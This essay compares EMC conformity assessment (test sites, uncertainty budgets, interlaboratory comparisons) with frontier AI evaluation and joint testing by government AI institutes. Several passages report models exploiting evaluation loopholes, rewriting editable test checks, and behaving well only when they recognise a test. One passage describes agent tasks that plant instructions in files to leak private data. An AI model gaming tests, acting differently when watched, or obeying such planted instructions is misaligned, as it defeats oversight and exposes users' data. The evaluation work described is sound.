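# What AI model conformity assessment could borrow from electromagnetic compatibility testing

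## Radio interference, conformity assessment and frontier model evaluation

Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) is the ability of equipment to work near other equipment without disturbing it or being disturbed by it. Nearly all electrical products give off some unwanted radio energy. Regulators in the United States and the European Union require manufacturers to keep this energy within limits and to have evidence that they have done so before selling a product. The procedures for producing this evidence are called conformity assessment.

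AI has no assessment system as settled as the one for electromagnetic compatibility (EMC). The companies that build the most capable models test them before release, including for whether they can help someone make weapons, but there is little agreement on methods or on what a given result should permit. EMC testing has some promise as a source of ideas because the products it covers change quickly, there are far too many of them for a government to test, and many reach the market on the manufacturer's own declaration that they comply.

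### A power supply and a radio

A cheap plug-in power supply efficiently converts mains voltage into the few volts a gadget needs by switching the current on and off many thousands of times a second. Each abrupt switch also creates energy at multiples of the switching frequency, called harmonics, some of which fall in radio bands. The cables act as an aerial, and a listener across the room hears a buzz instead of a weak station. In *Switching Power Supplies a More Common Noise Source than Power Lines*, the laboratory manager of ARRL, the American radio amateurs' association, puts most of the blame on these "little wall warts". Many are imports that do not necessarily meet the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator.

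Emission is the disturbance that the power supply sends out, through the air or back along the wiring. Immunity is the ability of the radio, or any other equipment, to keep working when a disturbance arrives. *Mastering EMC compliance in legal metrology* (Mergler, 2025) gives examples where money depends on immunity. Supermarket scales, fuel pumps and household electricity meters must measure accurately amid everyday electromagnetic noise. If a scale misreads whenever a phone transmits beside it, the scale has an immunity fault, even if the phone meets every limit that applies to it.

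American rules mainly limit emissions. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) describes the agency's authority over the "interference potential" of equipment that emits radio-frequency energy. That authority mainly protects radio communication. When a transmitter interferes with a stereo or door intercom, the FCC leaves the two parties to resolve it because, according to O'Reilly's *EMI to Consumer Electronics*, the audio equipment is at fault for not rejecting the unwanted signal. EU law also requires immunity. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive 2014/30/EC* (2023) describes a law, first adopted in 1989, under which equipment must not disturb other equipment and must itself have an appropriate level of immunity.

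These rules offer only modest assurance. According to an FCC notice printed in a manual from ZTE, a Chinese manufacturer, the limits provide "reasonable protection", with "no guarantee that interference will not occur in a particular installation". The suggested remedy starts with turning the equipment off and on to see whether the noise stops. The EU directive is not a health and safety law; other legislation covers products that might hurt someone. Interference can endanger an emergency radio service, but a bad power supply usually just spoils a broadcast.

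### The steps of conformity assessment

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". For the power supply, the requirement is an emission limit. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. Requiring a water pipe to withstand a certain pressure, rather than to be copper of a certain gauge, leaves the maker free to choose the material. An emission limit is a performance requirement because any circuit that stays within it is acceptable. The requirement also has to cover what people care about. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a safety standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does little to show that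 the pot is safe.

The next element is a test method, a written procedure that controls the conditions of measurement so that results from different occasions are comparable. Whoever carries it out must be competent. A laboratory can show its competence through accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognises that it is able and impartial enough for named tasks. The laboratory's report is only evidence. A person or organisation must review it and decide whether the product meets the requirement before anyone issues a statement of conformity. The statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certificate if an independent body does. ISO/IEC adds that neither is in itself a legal guarantee. Later checks, called surveillance in the vocabulary, repeat some of the work on products from the factory or the shop shelf, because a sample that passed last year is weak evidence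 about this year's production.

The vocabulary also sorts assessors by their relation to the product. A first-party assessor is the provider itself. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a large customer does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Because the criterion is control, ISO/IEC still counts an assessment as first-party if the provider hires an outside consultant but controls the work.

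In the American system, laboratories test transmitters, and private firms called Telecommunication Certification Bodies (TCBs) review the measurements and grant certificates. According to the FCC's guidance, however, the maker or importer of a switching power supply can sell it under their own declaration, without applying to anyone. The EU directive leaves even more to the manufacturer, because outside assessment is voluntary for everything it covers. The table compares both regimes with the practice for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

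| Step | United States (FCC) | EU (EMC Directive) | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | FCC technical rules | Essential requirements in the directive; detail in European standards | Mostly the AI developer's own safety framework; a few laws |
| Testing | Accredited laboratory for certification; no recognised laboratory needed for self-declaration | Manufacturer, or a laboratory it chooses | AI developer; sometimes a private evaluator or government institute |
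| Check on the tester | Accreditation bodies and the FCC, for certification | Member states, for the notified bodies they designate | No established accreditation |
| Decision and statement | TCB certifies; otherwise maker or importer declares | Manufacturer declares; notified body optional | AI developer decides and publishes its own account |
| Later checks | TCBs retest samples; FCC can demand test reports | National market surveillance authorities | Few; mostly one-off tests |

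### What a frontier model evaluation is

An evaluation runs a model through a set of tasks and grades its outputs. The score depends on the model and on the evaluation setup, which is everything else that affects the score, including the prompts, the tools the model may use, the time it gets and the way the grader marks the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks.

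Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, including whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators choose stand-in tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and compare the model's answers with those of human experts. They may also need a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues include such versions among the kinds of access an outside assessor might get, because refusals would otherwise distort measurements of what the model can do.

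*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after this kind of testing in 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. An EMC laboratory has no obvious category for such a result, because it tests whether a device such as a power supply is over or under a limit, give or take the measurement uncertainty.

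Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it is able to do. An evaluator might set a programming task that the model cannot finish honestly, leave the file of pass/fail checks editable, and count how often the model rewrites the checks. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use. The latter is a particular problem for behaviour tests, because a model that recognises the test might behave well only while it lasts.

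Neither kind of evaluation corresponds exactly to emission or immunity. A model's resistance to users who try to talk it out of its safeguards is probably AI's closest equivalent to immunity, but when that resistance fails, the harm can fall on other people, as it does with emission.

AI developers run many of these tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues also count a few government bodies and a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit these two government bodies with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025),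 an industry body, also considers outside assessment a valuable complement to internal safety work. It says the right mix depends partly on how close a model is to a capability threshold and how much expertise the developer has in-house.

These outside evaluators may not all be third parties in the ISO/IEC sense. Brundage and colleagues found that deeper access usually came through bespoke contracts, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Whether this influence amounts to control probably varies by contract. Where it does, the work would count as first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, however independent the evaluator is in other respects. Government institutes are also hard to classify, because ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect consumers and the public among its examples of second parties.

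### Earlier comparisons with other industries

Lawmakers have already applied product-testing procedures to AI. In ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments*, a manager at the certification company BSI says the Act's procedure comes largely from product testing regulation. LNE, the French laboratory behind *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) Testing*, tests equipment using antennas and shielded chambers and also offers to assess AI systems. Two groups have looked to other industries for evidence on whether this borrowing is wise.

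In December 2024 Microsoft, itself an AI developer, convened experts from civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and it published their case studies the following year. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* concludes that testing is a reliable governance tool when people carefully define what they are measuring, standardise how they measure it, and know how to interpret the result. EMC testing seems especially strong on standardisation. Other findings are less encouraging for the comparison. The strict pre-market regimes gave strong assurance but cost a great deal and adapted slowly, and the experts on genome editing and nanoscience found it hard to set risk thresholds before anyone knew how a technology would be used. An emission limit is that kind of threshold,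 since it applies to a power supply regardless of what the buyer plugs into it.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, draw lessons from food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing (paid attacks on a client's computer systems) and financial auditing. Their discussion of consumer products is the closest to EMC. They cite CE marking, the EU's conformity mark, and the law on radio equipment as evidence that self-declaration can work alongside third-party assessment. The manufacturer tests against recognised standards, keeps the documentation and accepts legal responsibility. Retailers ask for the paperwork, and authorities spot-check products and can order recalls. The argument is reasonable, but it takes only a few paragraphs and includes no figures on how many declared products comply.

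The aviation case supports the opposite conclusion. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management.

A search found no detailed comparison between EMC testing and the assessment of AI models. The cases below therefore draw on two separate literatures, one on EMC and one on AI evaluation. The inferences from one to the other are more open to challenge than the facts in either.

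The contrast between the CE mark and the 737 MAX suggests that self-declaration is neither good nor bad in general, so the question for each feature of EMC regulation is what condition makes it work there and whether that condition holds for AI models. According to Carnahan and Phelps, regulators generally accept self-declaration where the consequences of a bad product are low, where there are suitable penalties for selling one, or where there are suitable ways to remove it from the market. An electrically noisy power supply easily meets the first condition, but a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon does not. Whether a model can be removed from the market depends on how it was released. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers faster than shops can withdraw a product from sale, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

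## Measuring a computer's radio emissions in a standard test

A desktop computer's processor, memory and power supply produce radio noise, which often escapes mainly through the cables plugged into the computer. How much of it reaches an antenna depends on the room, the positions of the cables and antenna, and what the computer is doing. Test standards fix most of these conditions in advance, because otherwise the same computer could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

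American laboratories use the standard ANSI C63.4. Many other countries follow standards from CISPR, the International Special Committee on Radio Interference, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CISPR 32 covers computers and other multimedia equipment, and the CISPR 16 series covers instruments and methods. The American and international procedures are similar enough to describe together.

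EMC tests are simplified stand-ins for the disturbances that occur in practice, according to *無線周波妨害波及びイミュニティ測定装置の技術的条件*, the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' version of CISPR 16-4-2, which covers measurement uncertainty. The simplification is acceptable if passing the test correlates statistically with behaving well over the product's lifetime. A laboratory testing one computer cannot check that correlation, so its job is to get the same number that any other competent laboratory would get.

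### Setting up the computer

The test first requires a place free of other signals and stray reflections. eCFR's *§ 15.31 Measurement standards* (2026), from the online edition of the US federal regulations, lists an open area test site as the preferred location. This is a flat outdoor space with a metal ground plane and nothing nearby to reflect radio waves. The regulation also allows other sites if calibration shows that their results match those of an open site. The usual alternative is a semi-anechoic chamber, a steel room with absorbing material on the walls and ceiling and a bare metal floor. The steel keeps out broadcast signals, which can make measurement impossible at some frequencies on an open site. The motors that turn the chamber's table and raise its antenna may add noise, because they also emit radio waves.

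The computer stands on a non-conducting table 80 cm high, with the antenna 3 m away. Laboratories measure the distance from the nearest point of an imaginary boundary drawn around the computer, its accessories and their cables, so that they all measure from the same place. These rules prevent fairly small errors. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a table 1 cm too high or too low changes the result by about 0.1 decibels (dB), and a 10 cm error in the distance changes it by about 0.3 dB. The decibel is a logarithmic unit for ratios, and for field strength, 6 dB is roughly a doubling and 20 dB is a factor of ten.

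Cables strongly affect the measurement. At 150 MHz a radio wave is 2 m long, so a mains lead or monitor cable is about the right length to work as an antenna. Under the American regulation, the laboratory connects an ordinary retail accessory to one of each type of port. Each lead is the length customers will use, or 1 m if that is unknown. ANSI C63.4 controls how the cables hang. Interference Technology's *Egregious errors in electromagnetic radiation evaluation* describes one of the standard's layouts, in which the cable comes back up to the tabletop and loops down again, staying at least 40 cm above the ground plane. This removes differences in cable length, in the number of accessories and in how closely the cables couple to the metal floor. The technician still moves the cables within the layout to find the position with the highest emissions.

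The computer also has to be busy during the test, because an idle machine usually emits less. The regulation requires the technician to set any controls the customer can reach to maximise emissions, and to exercise the accessories fully. In practice, a test program keeps the disk, network and graphics active, often while rows of the letter H scroll across the screen. The aim is to measure the worst case within normal use, and the regulation does not require testing every possible combination of equipment.

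### Searching for the highest reading

A computer radiates more strongly in some directions than in others, and the strongest direction changes with frequency. The table turns through a full circle during the test so that placing the computer with its quiet side towards the antenna gives no advantage. The technician measures with the antenna horizontal and then vertical, because an antenna in one orientation picks up little of a wave that vibrates in the other.

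The antenna also moves up and down between 1 m and 4 m because the metal floor reflects part of the wave. The reflected part can reinforce or cancel the part that travels straight to the antenna. With the computer 0.8 m above the floor and the antenna at 2.5 m, the reflected path is about 1 m longer than the direct one, which is half a wavelength at 150 MHz. A horizontally polarised wave also reverses when it reflects from metal, so the two parts arrive in step and the reading is high. At another height or frequency they might nearly cancel, so a laboratory with a fixed antenna could miss a strong emission.

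Receivers would also give different readings if each maker chose its own design. Between 30 MHz and 1 GHz, the standard receiver measures through a filter 120 kHz wide. A wider filter would let in more of any noise that spreads across the band, which would raise the reading even though the computer had not changed.

The standard also specifies the detector, the part of the receiver that turns a fluctuating signal into one number. The quasi-peak detector charges in about a millisecond and takes about half a second to discharge. A click once a second therefore produces a much lower reading than the same click a thousand times a second, which roughly matches how annoying each would be to someone listening to the radio. Quasi-peak measurements are slow, so technicians commonly sweep the band with a faster peak detector first. A quasi-peak reading cannot exceed the peak reading, so only the frequencies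 where the peak comes near the limit need the slower measurement.

### From the receiver reading to a field strength

Suppose the search finds its worst emission at 150 MHz. The receiver shows the voltage at its own input, but the limit applies to the field in the air 3 m from the computer. To get from one to the other, the technician uses this formula:

field strength = receiver reading + antenna factor + cable loss − amplifier gain

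The antenna factor is the ratio of the field at the antenna to the voltage the antenna delivers. The cable to the receiver weakens the signal and any amplifier strengthens it, so testers calculate the field in decibels by adding the antenna factor and cable loss to the receiver's reading and subtracting the amplifier's gain. In ordinary units, they would multiply and divide instead.

For this example the receiver reads 28.0 dBµV (decibels relative to one microvolt), the antenna factor at 150 MHz is 12.5 dB per metre, the cable loses 1.8 dB and there is no amplifier:

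28.0 + 12.5 + 1.8 − 0 = 42.3 dBµV/m

eCFR's *§ 15.109 Radiated emission limits* (2026) sets the limit for Class B devices, which include home computers, at 150 microvolts per metre, measured at 3 m, for frequencies between 88 and 216 MHz. This equals 20 × log₁₀(150), or 43.5 dBµV/m. The computer's emissions at this frequency are 1.2 dB below the limit, at about 130 microvolts per metre.

The computer has to stay within the emission limit at every frequency the regulations cover. The limit is 100 microvolts per metre from 30 to 88 MHz, 200 from 216 to 960 MHz and 500 above 960 MHz, and the stricter value applies where two bands meet. The laboratory need not report emissions more than 20 dB below the limit.

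### Checking the site and the instruments

The arithmetic assumes that the chamber behaves like an ideal site and that the antenna factor is right. The laboratory has to check both before it tests any product.

A laboratory validates its test site by sending a known signal from one antenna to another and measuring how much weaker it is on arrival. It repeats this at several positions in the space where products will stand. Under CISPR 16-1-4, the measured loss must be within 4 dB of the theoretical loss for a perfect site. A chamber with poor absorbers fails because reflections from the walls disturb the signal. The tolerance is wide partly because the check itself is uncertain. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, most of that uncertainty comes from the antenna factors of the two antennas, so a site at the edge of the tolerance does not necessarily cause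 a 4 dB error in product measurements.

The site can still matter a good deal. In *Uncertainty evaluations in EMC measurements*, Carobbi (2009) took the same signal source, antenna, analyser, cables and staff to 14 nominally equivalent fully anechoic rooms, which have absorber on the floor as well. Repeated measurements in one room agreed to within about 0.3 dB, but results varied much more between rooms. Two small rooms without ferrite tiles on the walls stood out enough that Carobbi reanalysed the data without them.

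A test laboratory can trust its instruments because of a chain of comparisons. A calibration laboratory measures the antenna, the cable and the receiver against its reference equipment. Another laboratory has calibrated that equipment against a better reference, and so on up to a national metrology institute, such as NIST in the United States or METAS in Switzerland, which maintains the national standards of measurement. Each step adds uncertainty, and the calibration certificate lists the total. If one step is missing, nobody can say how far the 12.5 dB in the example might be from the true antenna factor.

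An unbroken calibration chain does not guarantee that the laboratories near the top of it agree. Interference Technology's *Laboratory data demonstrate the need for an international standard on EMC antenna* reports that ten laboratories calibrated the same set of horn antennas and their results differed by more than 9 dB in the worst case. An error of that size in the antenna factor would pass directly into every field strength measured with the antenna. Zeier (2009), in *EURAMET Project 1064*, reports a comparison among two national institutes and four commercial laboratories for the pulse generators that calibrate EMC receivers, and knew of no earlier comparison for the same quantity.

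### How far laboratories disagree

A laboratory with a valid site and calibrated instruments can still make mistakes. Proficiency tests can reveal these mistakes by having many laboratories measure the same object. Carobbi and Bonci (2022), in *Results of a Recently Concluded Interlaboratory Comparison on CISPR 25 ALSE*, describe the usual arrangement. A coordinator builds a stable signal source, which the laboratories pass from one to the next. Each laboratory measures it with its everyday equipment and reports to the coordinator. The coordinator calculates the reference value only after the last laboratory has reported, using an average that resists extreme results. In the simplest scoring system, the coordinator divides each laboratory's deviation from the reference by the standard deviation of the group. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 calls for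 action.

*Proficiency Testing of Radiated Emission Measurements PTC(RE-30-6000-IX)* (Carobbi, 2026) reports a test in which a battery-powered source was sent to 11 participants between May 2025 and March 2026. Below 1 GHz, laboratories that used a semi-anechoic chamber had almost the same setup as for the desktop computer, with an 80 cm table and an antenna moving between 1 m and 4 m. The participants' results at ten frequencies lay between 10 dB below and 5 dB above the reference value. The standard deviation ranged from 0.8 to 3.1 dB across these frequencies and was 2.2 dB at 99 MHz, the frequency closest to the example. Only one of the 104 results required action, after allowing for each laboratory's declared uncertainty. This was a good performance by the standards of the field, but the standard deviation at 99 MHz was still nearly twice the computer's margin of 1.2 dB.

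Feedback from these exercises can improve later results. Carobbi and Bonci ran theirs with 19 laboratories on a test method for car parts, after an earlier round in 2016–17 that also produced 19 sets of results. In the earlier round, the standard deviation between 1 and 30 MHz averaged 4 dB and exceeded 6 dB at some frequencies. For the second round, they advised participants to clean the metal surfaces where the source touched the ground plane, route the antenna cable away from the source and turn the antenna over to check its balance. The highest standard deviation fell to 3.3 dB, though the advice probably does not explain all of the improvement, because some laboratories had also adopted a new procedure for checking their chambers.

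A travelling source is much easier to measure than a computer, because it runs on its own battery and has no mouse or mains lead. *Results of the CISPR/A radiated emission round robin test* (Beeckman and Goedbloed, 2001) describes an exercise designed to separate instrument uncertainty from the uncertainty added by the product and its cables. The laboratories measured one object with a very tightly specified setup and another made up of three boxes with connecting cables and mains leads. The full analysis, *Uncertainty analysis of the CISPR/a radiated emission round-robin test results* (Goedbloed and Beeckman, 2004), concludes that the product and its cables contribute to the uncertainty of a real compliance test, as well as the instruments.

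Lee, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Enhance the test reproducibility of radiated emission by defined cable termination*, measured real products at different laboratories under CISPR 22, the predecessor of CISPR 32 for computers, and the results differed by up to 11.9 dB. The main cause was the electrical impedance of each laboratory's mains supply, which affected how strongly the power cable radiated. The standard controlled the cable's position but not the impedance of the supply it was plugged into. An adapter that gave the cable the same impedance everywhere cut the largest difference to 6.4 dB.

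Practitioners describe similar disagreements. In the case from *Egregious errors in electromagnetic radiation evaluation*, two sites differed by up to 25 dB at some frequencies, although the equipment, cables and antennas at the suspect site were all within specification. A contributor to Interference Technology's *Elephants in the test room roundtable commentary* recalls differences of at least 10 dB between test houses in a simple, tightly controlled comparison. These are anecdotes, and people tend to remember bad cases, but the measurements by Lee and colleagues make them easier to believe.

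### How CISPR treats uncertainty

CISPR 16-4-2 gives laboratories a method for estimating how much error their instruments and site might introduce. The model in Japan's version adds 16 correction terms to the receiver reading, antenna factor and cable loss. The best estimate for most of them is zero, but each has a range within which the true correction probably lies. The table gives the document's example for a horizontal antenna at 3 m, between 30 and 200 MHz.

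| Source of uncertainty | Assumed range (dB) | Standard uncertainty (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect test site | ±4.0 | 1.63 |
| Antenna factor | ±2.0 | 1.00 |
| Receiver's response to the height of pulses | ±1.5 | 0.87 |
| Receiver's response to the repetition rate of pulses | ±1.5 | 0.87 |
| Mismatch between antenna and receiver | +0.9 / −1.0 | 0.67 |
| Change of antenna factor with height | ±1.0 | 0.58 |
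| Receiver's accuracy on a steady signal | ±1.0 | 0.50 |
| Everything else combined | | 0.44 |

To combine the entries in the last column, the laboratory takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 2.53 dB, and the test site accounts for about two-fifths of the sum of squares. Doubling the result gives the expanded uncertainty, and the true value should lie within this 5.06 dB of the measurement about 95% of the time. For the computer, the 95% range runs from about 37.2 to 47.4 dBµV/m, or from 73 to 233 microvolts per metre, and the limit of 150 is well inside it.

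CISPR compares each laboratory's expanded uncertainty with a reference value. For radiated emissions between 30 MHz and 1 GHz, measured on an open site or in a semi-anechoic chamber, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives this value as 6.3 dB. It comes from the least favourable of the document's worked examples, with a vertical antenna at 3 m that the laboratory does not tilt towards the product. If a laboratory's uncertainty is above 6.3 dB, it must add the excess to its measured value before comparing the result with the limit. Otherwise, it adds nothing for uncertainty.

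The American limit can illustrate this rule, although Section 15.109 does not include it. The laboratory's expanded uncertainty is 5.06 dB, so it compares its reading of 42.3 directly with the limit of 43.5 and passes the computer. A laboratory with an uncertainty of 8.0 dB would have to add 1.7 dB to the same reading, and the computer would fail at 44.0. With this reading, the computer would pass at any laboratory whose uncertainty was 7.5 dB or less.

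The computer passed, but its true emission may still be above the limit of 43.5. The chance of this is about 32% if the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the computer. A computer that measured 44.7, 1.2 dB over the limit, would fail despite the same chance that its true value was acceptable. The rule therefore leaves radio users with the risk that a product over the limit passes, and manufacturers with the risk that one under it fails.

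Regulators could divide the risk of error differently. If a product had to measure below the limit by the full expanded uncertainty, it would need a reading of about 38.4 dBµV/m or less, and manufacturers would pay for more filtering and shielding than many products need. If an authority could reject only products that measured above the limit by the same amount, it could not reject anything up to about 48.6 dBµV/m, and radio listeners would put up with more noise. The choice between these rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and for an ordinary computer neither is very serious.

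Under the CISPR compromise, a laboratory that reduces its uncertainty from 6 dB to 3 dB gets no benefit, and a manufacturer with a marginal product might gain by choosing a laboratory whose readings tend to be low. The rule also counts only uncertainty from the instruments and the site. Japan's ministry acknowledges that, strictly speaking, compliance decisions should include uncertainty from the product itself, such as unstable emissions or an incompletely defined setup, but it lets product standards use the narrower rule. The 11.9 dB differences that Lee and colleagues found show how large the omitted uncertainty can be.

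A second test may therefore contradict the first even if neither laboratory made a mistake. IEC's *CISPR TR 16-4-1* (2009), which deals with the wider uncertainty in a statement that a product complies, includes a procedure for retesting an approved product at another laboratory. A manufacturer who expects such a retest has good reason to want more than 1.2 dB of margin. All of this applies to a single computer; how many samples are needed to represent a whole production run is a separate statistical question.

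### What the method depends on

The most basic condition for such a test is a physical quantity that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Laboratories can trace measurements of field strength to national standards, and in simple cases they can calculate the expected value from theory. The calculation matters when every laboratory makes the same mistake. In the 2016–17 comparison of the method for car parts, the laboratories' average at 1 MHz was 15 dB away from the value calculated for the source. A laboratory could have matched the others and still been badly wrong, and only the calculation exposed the error. AI model scores also vary with who runs the test, but they have no obvious equivalent to this calculation.

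The sample must also stay the same from one test to the next. Carobbi had every participant in the 2026 exercise check the source with a small probe before measuring it, and its output had to be within 3 dB of the expected value. When the source's charging circuit failed, one participant had to wait for the repair before taking measurements. A desktop computer is less steady than a purpose-built source, but its circuit boards and metal case do not change between tests. If the manufacturer keeps the sample, the accessories and the test program, another laboratory can try to repeat the result.

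Finally, someone has to know how to find the worst case. For a computer, a technician searches by changing a few things by hand or by motor, such as the table's angle, the antenna's height, the cables and the workload. Each change shows up on the receiver almost at once, and engineers know from physics which ones are likely to matter. The search could still miss a graphics card that is noisy only during a game, if the test program never loads it properly. The single number can also mislead when designers work with the detector in mind. Spread-spectrum clocks, for example, vary their frequency slightly so that less of their energy falls within the receiver's filter at any moment.

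## Repeating a frontier model evaluation in different hands

EMC laboratories measure how far they disagree by sending one signal source round and comparing the readings. An international network of government AI institutes has tried something similar with models. The network started in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count three published joint exercises. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran a smaller joint test of whether AI agents (models that use software tools for multi-step tasks) expose sensitive data during ordinary use.

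### Three institutes and one model

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The UK and the US gave error margins of only 0.6 and 0.5 points, which were too small to indicate how much another institute's score might differ.

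The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time tuning detailed instructions to the test, and scored 82.7. Debugging cannot remove this gap, because each institute measured the model correctly but gave it a different amount of help.

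Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each later exercise also ran the models, so these exercises provide less evidence of how much institutes differ. In the second exercise, Singapore tested two models in all ten languages. Australia and Japan each reran one language to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts in advance made the results of the cybersecurity part of the exercise quicker to review.

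### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise was the network's largest up to then. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity.

For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, and the agent passes by refusing. In others the request is harmless, but a file contains instructions to send private data to a stranger, or the request is so vague that a careless agent might leak something. Singapore ran the main test in every language with the same simulated tools, the same two models as agents and another two as judges. People who knew each language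 then marked the results by hand, using a common guide.

Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. Each figure comes from a single run. The test itself probably caused some of the spread, because the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail.

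The human markers also disagreed about what was safe, for example whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some chose pass or fail for cases that others marked as impossible to judge. The larger model's English pass rate appears as 57.1% in the Canadian institute's chapter but 60% in the French one.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity strand on two models with published weights, E and F. The agents had to find hidden strings of text in 40 hard practice puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In the baseline, they had ten attempts per puzzle, access to Python and the command line, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, was 0.7. The institutes first ran this baseline to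 keep their setups consistent, then changed one setting at a time. The table gives the results, with a row on graders from the fraud and leakage strand.

| Part of the setup | Change or comparison | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two versions with extra reasoning instructions | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%; Model F fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Tools | Python or command-line tool removed | Slightly lower success; without Python, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
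| Sampling | Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; little effect on Model F |
| Budget | Limit doubled to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Grader | AI judges compared with human markers | One judge disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, the other on 23–41%, depending on the language |

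Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the cybersecurity runs, and the result somewhat surprised them. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. The report's closing summary has Model F instead, but the data and the main analysis point to E. Model F's runs also had two other limits on unlikely words, so the same temperature was not quite an equivalent setting for both models. This may explain why Model F was less sensitive to it.

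The exercise covered two models and only two variations each of the prompts and tools, and the confidence intervals were wide, so it does not show that these settings hardly matter. Average scores can also hide a lot of variation between attempts. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F had both successes and failures on 45 puzzles, and Model E on 39. An evaluator who counted a puzzle as solved after one success in ten would report a much higher score from the same runs.

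Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that agents are often sensitive to trivial rewording of their instructions. This is compatible with the network's result if rewording affects which tasks an agent passes more than how many it passes.

Faults in the test computers were another source of error. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for a file.

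### A worked example of score variation

Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind the evaluator cares about, the standard error of the pass rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

and the 95% range is about ±10 points. Now suppose that competent evaluators, each building their own setup for this test, get results that differ with a standard deviation of 6 points. Independent errors combine as squares, so the total is

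√(5² + 6²) = 7.8 points

and the 95% range widens to about ±15 points. The reported 50% could stand for anything from 35% to 65%.

The 6-point figure is an assumption. In the 2024 pilot, the standard deviation was 4.7 points for the three SQuAD2.0 scores and 3.4 points for the first GSM8K scores. Evaluators can differ on more settings in agent tests than in tests with short questions, so 6 is plausible, but a proper estimate would need many evaluators to run the same agent test.

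A larger test does not solve the problem. With 1,000 tasks, the first error shrinks to 1.6 points, but the total is still 6.2 and the range about ±12. If the evaluators instead kept the 100 tasks and compared their code and logs until they differed by only 1 point, the range would be about ±10. In the pilot, debugging cut the standard deviation on GSM8K to 0.9 points, which suggests that this is sometimes achievable, although scores on that test were close to 100%, leaving little room for disagreement.

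### What the guidance asks evaluators to fix and disclose

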